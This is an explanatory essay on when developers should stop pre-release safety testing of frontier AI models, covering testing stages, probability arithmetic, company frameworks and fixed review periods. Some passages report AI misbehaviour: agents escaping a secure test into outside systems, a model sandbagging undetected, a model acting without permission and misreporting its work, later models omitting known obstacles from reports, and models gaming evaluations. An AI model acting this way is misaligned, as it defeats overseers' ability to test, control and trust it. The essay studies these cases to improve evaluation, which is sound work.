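# When to stop testing an AI model before release

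## What a stopping rule has to decide

Before a company releases a strong AI model, its own staff and outside specialists test it for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or at helping someone make a biological weapon. Each test is called a capability evaluation, and all the evaluations run on one model before the release decision make up a testing campaign. A campaign has no natural end, because testers can always write another question, allow the model another attempt or bring in another expert, and any of these may reveal a danger that earlier tests missed. But every extra day of testing delays access for the people who would use the model. A stopping rule is a rule, set in advance, for determining from the results so far whether to keep testing or make the release decision.

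Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced this choice when it launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's test results for the model, covers a wide range of safety evaluations. Outside testers had less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public statements that miclchen made with an AI model's help and spot-checked, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with the model and its American counterpart, CAISI, had a one-week window. Apollo Research, an independent evaluation organisation, received one checkpoint (a saved version of a model during or after training) on 24 January and another on 26 January. Apollo expected that the experiments it wanted would take a significant amount of time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.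 The missing assessment was not evidence that the model was either safe or unsafe. Anthropic could have waited for a result from Apollo but launched the model without one.

### A typical campaign

Testing campaigns usually start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes this practice among the association's member companies. Automated comparisons against earlier models come first and take days. Tests of particular skills whose absence keeps an attacker from causing serious harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulations of large parts of an attack cost so much that developers may not be able to run them for every model. Each of these steps is a stage, and its result can trigger the next.

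Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a recent example. The model scored 0.58 on one of the automated question sets, a virology test with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. In the long agent tasks, the model worked alone with software tools. In one, it had 24 hours and a graphics processor to predict which of 1,000 altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly.

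Human experts then red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to draw out harmful behaviour. They worked through catastrophic scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. One chemist gave it 0 while two others found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which shows how much a verdict can depend on who is on the panel.

Another kind of study measures how much a model helps novices. In the design the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps with or without the model, and the researchers compare success rates. Anthropic's campaign included a related exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists'.

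Some outside evaluations are partly reviews of the developer's own evidence. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to the model for ten business days and called its work a preliminary assessment. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

No developer runs every test on every model. Anthropic may skip costly work such as trials with novices when a model does not advance the frontier, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. This reasoning belongs in a stopping rule, since a test that could not change the decision is not worth a day's delay.

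### The four parts of a stopping rule

A usable stopping rule has to specify what the testers observe, when they examine it, which actions they can take, and how serious each possible error would be.

Testers often examine a model that differs somewhat from the one the public gets. Anthropic's red-teamers generally used an earlier version of the model from which the company had removed the training against harmful answers. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after testing revealed a problem, and the UK institute could not verify that the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI replied that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. Developers can also gather evidence outside formal tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

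Results can shorten or lengthen testing only if someone looks at them before it ends. Anthropic evaluates several checkpoints during training and judges the release candidate partly by the trend across them. Checking results more often lets a developer react sooner, but it also makes it more likely that a chance fluctuation will be mistaken for a finding.

At each look at the test results, a developer can keep testing, release the model, release it with restrictions, or withhold it. OpenAI took more than one of these actions with a single model in 2026. In August, it said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in its coming model Astra, so it slowed the release and expanded testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that by then the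 company had concluded that Astra did reach its Critical level for cybersecurity and had strengthened the protections accordingly. OpenAI had also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first.

A restricted release can add safeguards, limit who may use the model, or both. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Developers can also restrict a release when the evidence is unclear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

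Withholding a model is rarer. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped it after internal tests found that it behaved more deceptively than the earlier model and failed to stay within authorised tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. A test campaign that covered only capabilities could have passed the model, because the problem was its behaviour rather than a dangerous skill. OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

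The actions available to a developer affect how long it should test. A developer that can only release fully or withhold needs strong evidence before choosing, whereas one that can release to a few trusted users may end pre-release testing sooner and continue testing during the limited release. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that being able to change a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm.

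Developers also have to decide how much of the plan to settle in advance. Writing down the method before the tests begin makes it harder to change the standard once the scores are in. But testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it, so the Forum considers a fixed plan sometimes undesirable. A reasonable compromise is to let testers repair a broken test but not change the rule for how to act on the results. The Forum also describes developers who assign testing and decision-making to different people, so that project pressure falls less directly on the testers.

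### Repeating a task, leaving a stage, ending the campaign

"Enough testing" can refer to three different decisions, and people easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

Testers must decide when to stop repeating a single task. A model's results vary between attempts, so one success or failure proves little. Anthropic allowed eight attempts under each condition of the virus-shell task. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, it ran five trials for each of 41 known flaws in a browser component. More repetitions reduce the statistical error on one score but use more computing time and tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

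Leaving a stage is a separate decision because a precise score may still be a poor guide to danger. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten target pathogens. Yet Anthropic increasingly doubts that these scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically, and it intends to retire the test. More runs would not resolve that doubt, so testers in that position should leave the stage and look for better evidence, for example from experts.

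Before ending the campaign, the developer has to weigh the results of all the stages together, including any that conflict or are inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 passed several of Anthropic's marks for notable biological capability in automated tests, but the red-teamers reported that it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic gave weight to these weaknesses and concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

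### Two errors, and how a result changes a probability

When a developer stops testing and decides whether to pass a model, it can make two kinds of error. It can pass a dangerous model, which is a missed danger, or hold back an acceptable one, which is a false alarm. With a given set of tests, it can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. For example, if it withholds a model at the slightest bad sign, it will miss few dangers but hold back many acceptable models. Better or longer testing can reduce both errors, but takes time.

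The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers may send too many models on for deeper assessment because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than some additional testing. This reasoning is sound, but on its own it would justify testing forever. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which they call the evidence dilemma. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

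To find a stopping point, a developer needs to put the two errors on one scale. Four quantities are enough for a simple version.

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| p | the current probability that the model is dangerous, given the results so far | 0.10 |
| λ (lambda), the detection rate | the chance per day that testing exposes a danger, if there is one | 0.10 |
| L | the loss from releasing a dangerous model, counted in days of delay cost | 1,000 |
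| c, the delay cost | the cost of holding the model back for one more day | 1 |

The starting values are illustrative and do not describe any real model. Setting c to 1 means that harm is measured in days of delay, regardless of whom the delay harms. An L of 1,000 then means that releasing a dangerous model does as much damage as holding back an acceptable one for nearly three years.

Of the four, only p changes as results come in. Suppose testers know equally little about 1,000 models and p is 0.10, so 100 of the models are dangerous and 900 are acceptable. A day of testing correctly flags 10 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 1 in 100 of the acceptable ones, which makes 9. Of the 19 flagged models, 10 are dangerous, so p for a flagged model rises from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. Of the 981 models without a flag, 90 are dangerous, so p for these falls only to about 9.2 per cent.

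This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the tests never flag an acceptable model, the rule for one clean day is short:

new p = p(1 − λ) / (1 − pλ)

With the starting values, one clean day lowers p from 10 to 9.1 per cent, and ten in a row lower it to about 3.7 per cent.

How much clean days should reassure testers depends on λ, which testers seldom know. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, and some worrying capabilities came to light only after two months, according to unnamed sources cited by TechBriefly (2025). If dangers of that sort take 60 days on average to surface, λ is about 0.017, and ten clean days lower p only from 10 to about 8.6 per cent. This secondhand anecdote is too little evidence to estimate λ, but it suggests that 0.10 could be far too high for some dangers. An unmeasured risk is a danger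 that the tests in use would not reveal however long they ran. For such a risk, λ is zero and clean days do not change p.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Testing has become more expensive, and testers have less time to do it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now get days with a model where they once had weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with capped usage. Harder tests also cost more to build. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that to make a tougher hacking benchmark, he would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

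A day of testing may also reveal less than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This lowers λ in the notation above. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying of more capable models that "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder".

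Releases follow one another closely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and its cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 followed on 30 June, 24 July and 1 September. The ten business days of outside access that METR had would fill two thirds of the shortest interval between those cards. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Schedule pressure does not always lead to a release, as OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra shows, but there is now little time between one testing campaign and the next.

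Some evaluators think that a check at release comes too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued in remarks that Axios quoted that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests, before any customer saw it. OpenAI has partly accepted this point. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations, which check for unwanted behaviour and can block a model even from internal use. A decision about internal use needs the same four parts as a decision about release, but testing is itself risky because the model can do damage during the tests.

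## Stopping at a capability threshold

In a fixed-threshold design, testing ends when the results show whether the model has reached a set level of capability. The rule must specify that level and how sure testers must be that the model has or has not reached it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published capability levels, but they have published far less about the certainty they require, which mainly determines how long testing takes.

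### The levels in company frameworks

Each company sets out its levels in a safety framework, a public policy for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI was rewriting its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still used the framework's High and Critical levels to classify GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

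| Company | Levels | What follows when a model reaches one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon; help with new types; AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage; automated research | Weapons: filters against misuse, vetted access, security against theft. Sabotage: published reports on the risk. Research: also close monitoring of the company's own AI development |
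| OpenAI | High and Critical, for each of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High: security controls and, for the first two areas, safeguards against misuse before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, harmful manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for some of these and for misalignment | Security and deployment safeguards, then an assessment of the remaining risk; for critical levels, also a written safety case |

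The levels describe what people could do with a model, or what the model could do alone, and no single test measures that. A model reaches Anthropic's level for new weapons if a well-funded team that would otherwise need to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists could use the model instead. It reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. Anthropic's research level comes closest to a numerical threshold. It applies if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason.

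The companies therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores it chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide whether the model has reached that level or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Anthropic doesn't name deciding tests. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about them and instead asks developers for a strong argument.

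An alert threshold is one form of safety margin. Developers want a margin because users will find better prompts and tools after release, and because the model itself may improve between assessments. Anthropic once had a numerical margin, wide enough to cover a sixfold scaling-up of a model. Anthropic (2026) reports that by October 2024 it had found its evaluations in one area unsuited to setting this margin, because its techniques could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required only that a model be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and the table of thresholds in the 2026 policy has no numerical margin. Google DeepMind has an adjustable margin. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges it to be still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the alert threshold. That is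 sensible when the threshold was too cautious, but it also lets a developer change the threshold after seeing the results.

None of the three companies states how much evidence is enough. OpenAI comes closest, in that its advisory group may close the matter if the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds. But its chapter on measurement gives no values for those thresholds, and a deep dive has no stated end. Google DeepMind requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model and again after a substantial change. It deems the risk acceptable if the model has not reached any level, but its assessors decide how many failed attempts would show this, and the company concedes that assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises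 the continued reliance on internal judgement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A developer can sometimes establish a capability with very few results. When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it was relying on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had firmer evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led exercises, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run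 commands on the underlying machine, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

After such a demonstration, earlier failures hardly matter. In Astra's case, OpenAI no longer had to ask whether the model could do this kind of work at all. The case still needed some judgement, because OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" systems, and a handful of exploits may not count as many.

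This reasoning holds only when the test resembles the danger. Many automated tests measure something easier, such as background knowledge that an attacker would need. A model that fails an easy test of a necessary skill probably lacks the dangerous capability, while a model that passes may or may not have it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, makes this point about some of the company's own evaluations, which can help to rule out a capability level but do not establish that a model has reached it if it passes. Such tests can end a testing campaign early for weak models. Strong models pass them all, so testers have to use hard, realistic tasks and interpret the failures.

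Suppose a model succeeds at such a task with probability r on each attempt. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n failures and no success can ask how high r could be before that run became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5 per cent, the limit is the r for which

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For small r, the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so r is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If a model never succeeds in n independent trials, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The bound is 1 per cent after 300 failures and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. The confidence figure describes the method, in the sense that if the true rate were 1 per cent, testers would see 300 straight failures only about 5 per cent of the time.

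A small number of trials can rule out very little. Anthropic allowed eight attempts under each condition of its virus-shell task. Even if all eight failed, the true success rate could be as high as 31 per cent. (This figure comes from the full equation, because the short formula is rough for so few trials.) Even a bound of 1 per cent may not be reassuring if attackers can try often. At a 1 per cent success rate, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts matter more in hacking, where an attacker sees at once whether an exploit works, than in biology, where each failed design may take weeks in a laboratory.

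Some tests are also much easier to run 300 times than others. If each attempt needs a graphics processor for 24 hours, a developer with 300 processors can finish in a day. The same developer could not arrange 300 exercises with human experts on any realistic schedule. So the rule of three is mostly useful for automated tests, and evidence from expert panels has to support a conclusion in some other way.

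The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Repeated runs can easily fail to be independent. If the testers gave the model a faulty tool, all 300 attempts may fail for that one reason, and together they provide little more evidence than a single attempt. The 300 runs of one task also put no bound on the model's chance of success at a different task.

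The bound also applies only to the model as the testers used it. Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to show its full ability, and weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, which is reasonable because scores can also rise with the computing power a tester allows.

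Finally, failures count as evidence only if the model is trying to succeed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, in tests where researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, without being detected. Sandbagging is a more serious problem for ruling out a capability than anything in the arithmetic, because deliberate failures put no bound on r, however many there are. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. The Astra finding does not show that the model sandbags unprompted, but it does mean that testers cannot rely on monitoring alone to tell whether a run of failures is genuine.

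Ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold also gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold it used at the time, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that its case no longer depended only on the model being too weak. Other developers that cannot rule out a crossing may treat the threshold as crossed, as OpenAI has done.

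### Retesting until a model passes

A developer whose model fails a test can change the model and test again. This is often right, since the purpose of finding a problem is to fix it. But every retest is another chance for a dangerous model to pass by luck.

Suppose that each altered checkpoint is still dangerous and has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing the test. The chance that all five in a series fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the developer releases a checkpoint that passes, it therefore has about a 67 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model, compared with 20 per cent if it had tested only one.

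The figure assumes the five results are independent. If the changes are trivial, the checkpoints will tend to pass or fail together, and the danger grows more slowly. If the developer trains the model on the kind of question it failed, the danger grows faster, because each checkpoint gets better at the test without necessarily getting safer.

The first remedy is to use new tests that the developer did not see while making the repair. Old tests remain useful for checking that a known fault is gone. Before Astra's release, OpenAI used both kinds of test to check the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards. It reran the attacks that had worked in earlier rounds and began a new wave of red-teaming with its latest automated attackers.

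Developers should also publish the number of attempts, including those on checkpoints they later abandoned. A pass on the fifth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first, and outsiders who see only the final result cannot adjust for this.

Setting a stricter bar on each retry limits the total risk of missing a danger. A developer willing to accept a 20 per cent risk over the whole series can allow 10 per cent on the first attempt, 5 per cent on the second, 2.5 per cent on the third and so on. These never add up to more than 20 per cent, however long the series. For a capability that shows up in 1 per cent of trials, the extra work is modest. Testers would need 230 trials without a success on the first attempt, 299 on the second and 368 on the third. But a model that the developer really has fixed must also meet the stricter bar, so false alarms become more common.

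### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 because of its behaviour, which the levels in the frameworks mostly do not cover. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that in OpenAI's tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe.

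The same model was less likely than its predecessors to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within bounds. A developer cannot resolve such a trade-off by testing whether the model has reached a capability threshold, because the problem may be how the model uses skills that its users want.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, with matching safeguards, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days later. A second model at that level would therefore not in itself have been a reason to wait. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already announced in August that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

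Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation, along with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the price and usage limits of GPT-6.2 Sol with those of GPT-6.1 Sol, which implies that OpenAI had sold the cheaper 6.1 model while withholding the stronger one.

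The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Honest reporting was one of the two points on which the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had fallen short. The new models may well be better than the cancelled one, since the quoted comparison is with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But Jain's statement gave no numerical threshold, and without one or a count of attempts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or a model passed a retest by chance.

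### Thresholds and the price of time

The best case for thresholds is that other people can check them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue for explicit limits on risk partly because anyone can then see when a company weakens them. They favour rules that require a developer to pause if a model reaches a stated level of risk and its safeguards have not reached a stated level of effectiveness. With such a rule, engineers know in advance which protections to build. The rule can also have legal force, since California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

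Existing frameworks achieve only part of this. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks, in versions that predate the 2026 revisions, against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Only 8 of the 12 policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include conditions for halting development plans.

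Competition can also weaken the link between thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind takes into account what other public models can already do. Anthropic no longer commits to following its full recommendations regardless of what rivals do, arguing that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead. The arguments behind these policies concern whether a delay would reduce total risk, and they may be right, but the policies make it harder to predict a company's actions from its published thresholds.

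A more basic objection is that a threshold ignores the cost of delay. Take the illustrative starting values, with p at 10 per cent and λ at 0.10, and suppose that the tests never flag an acceptable model. A developer that has promised to test until p falls to 1 per cent will need 23 clean days. If λ is 0.017, it will need about 140, and if its tests cannot reveal the danger, it will never finish. The threshold stays at 1 per cent whether a day of delay costs 1 or 50, and whether L is 1,000 or 10.

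Some defenders of thresholds would count this as an advantage, since a manager under schedule pressure has less to bargain with when the rule doesn't depend on the schedule. But whoever chose 1 per cent over 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent had already made an implicit judgement about how much delay the extra safety was worth. A better defence is that a developer can derive the threshold from L, λ and c before testing begins. The rule would still be as easy to check, and critics could dispute the estimates behind it.

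## Testing for a fixed period

A fixed-length test ends after a set time or number of trials, whatever the results. The developer knows the end date in advance but cannot know how much the testers will have learned by then. If the developer instead tests until it reaches a set level of certainty, it cannot know when it will finish.

Governments, companies and researchers have adopted or proposed several fixed periods, but few are complete stopping rules. Some set a minimum or maximum time for evaluators, and others delay the use of a model without requiring anyone to test it.

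### The periods and what they delay

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of enough time to evaluate a model for most risks and with most methods. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give both their own evaluation teams and outside evaluators enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. The 20-day figure does not by itself bar an earlier release or permit a later one.

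AEF-1, a 2025 standard on minimum conditions for external evaluations, uses the same figure. It describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems, as quoted by miclchen.

In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered", and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and applies it. Developers that take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "trusted partners". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that this term is undefined. The Daily Signal's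 *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* quotes the clause and adds that the order creates no mandatory licence. Because 30 days is a maximum, an agency could spend two days on a model and still follow the order.

Outsiders can't easily tell how the order works in practice. The White House finalised a testing framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished, and, according to Semafor, officials did not plan to release the details. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that in the first two months an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to approved organisations for two weeks. De Mooy concludes from the GPT-5.6 case that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what happens when they run out or what justifies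 an extension.

In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer goes further and calls the arrangement involuntary licensing in practice, with requirements that nobody knows. A Semafor columnist is less concerned about the secrecy, arguing that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. If that is right, a completed review should not reassure the public much, because it was not meant to determine whether the model was safe to release.

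On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a wait that will delay some of the company's research. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait at least 14 days before using it to develop more capable successors. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, and to give people time to study a model before using it for that work.

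Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Global News points out that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, although Amodei said the company may lengthen it over time.

In November 2026, Anna Wang proposed barring developers from all internal use of a model, not just capabilities research, until X days after they register a checkpoint with an auditor. She did not specify X.

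The EU and US periods, by contrast, do not restrict internal use. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* uses this case to argue that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow internal use, because a wide gap between the two can itself be dangerous.

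### How long evaluators have had

The table below compares the two periods that involve evaluators with the time evaluators have had in practice. The figures up to GPT-5.5 come from miclchen's compilation, which quotes system cards and METR's reports. The last row comes from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1.

| Rule or model | Evaluator | Access | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code's example | Internal and external teams | Adequate for the tests | At least 20 business days |
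| Executive Order 14409 | US government | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not specified |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | From 9 days before launch | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | From four weeks before launch | Three weeks |
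| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | From 7 days before launch | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Not stated | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not stated |
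| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Not stated |

No evaluator in the table had 20 business days of documented work. METR came closest with GPT-5, receiving its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. But METR's evaluation took three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until the release. METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them. A sensible schedule needs such a gap, because findings that arrive on launch day can hardly change the decision to release.

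The figures mix calendar days with working days, which makes some periods look longer than they were. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks from 2 to 9 April, which is eight calendar days but only six weekdays. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini may describe the same period, since 15 working days are three weeks.

The number of days evaluators have access to a model can differ a good deal from the number of days they spend working on the evaluation. CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week and spent at least two or three days of it red-teaming, but the public record does not show how it spent the rest. Testers who share one capped connection may also spend part of their time waiting to use the model. Evaluators can also work without access, by building tests before the model arrives and analysing results after their access ends. A rule that counts only days of access is therefore a poor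 guide to how much testing will happen.

Some older campaigns were much longer. OpenAI gave red-teamers snapshots of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch, although there is no public figure for how long any one of them worked. Companies often don't publish how long they tested, so this isn't enough to establish that testing periods have become shorter across the industry. Still, every figure for 2026 in the table is at most half of the EU's example.

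### Why fix the length in advance

The main argument for a fixed period is that it protects testers from a company's launch deadline. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that external evaluators have to stay on a company's "good side" because it gives them access voluntarily, and that this leads to short testing windows. Evaluators who have to ask for another week are in a weak position, particularly when the launch date is already set, and a guaranteed four weeks would remove the need to ask.

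Evaluators can also plan around a known period. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what they can do in different lengths of time. With one to three weeks, evaluators can usually apply public benchmarks and basic red-teaming, which find obvious problems, but they seldom have time to design a new test, build tools around the model or rerun a failed test. With longer access, they can do these things and repeat tests often enough to trust the scores. Advance notice also matters, because an evaluator who learns of a model on the day it arrives will spend part of the period finding staff. Anthropic described the external testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as on "fairly short notice".

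A fixed period also prevents a developer from stopping at a convenient moment. At the illustrative detection rate of 0.10, a developer that stops after a clean first day will pass 90 per cent of dangerous models. If it has to test for 20 days, a dangerous model has only a 12 per cent chance of getting through without a flag.

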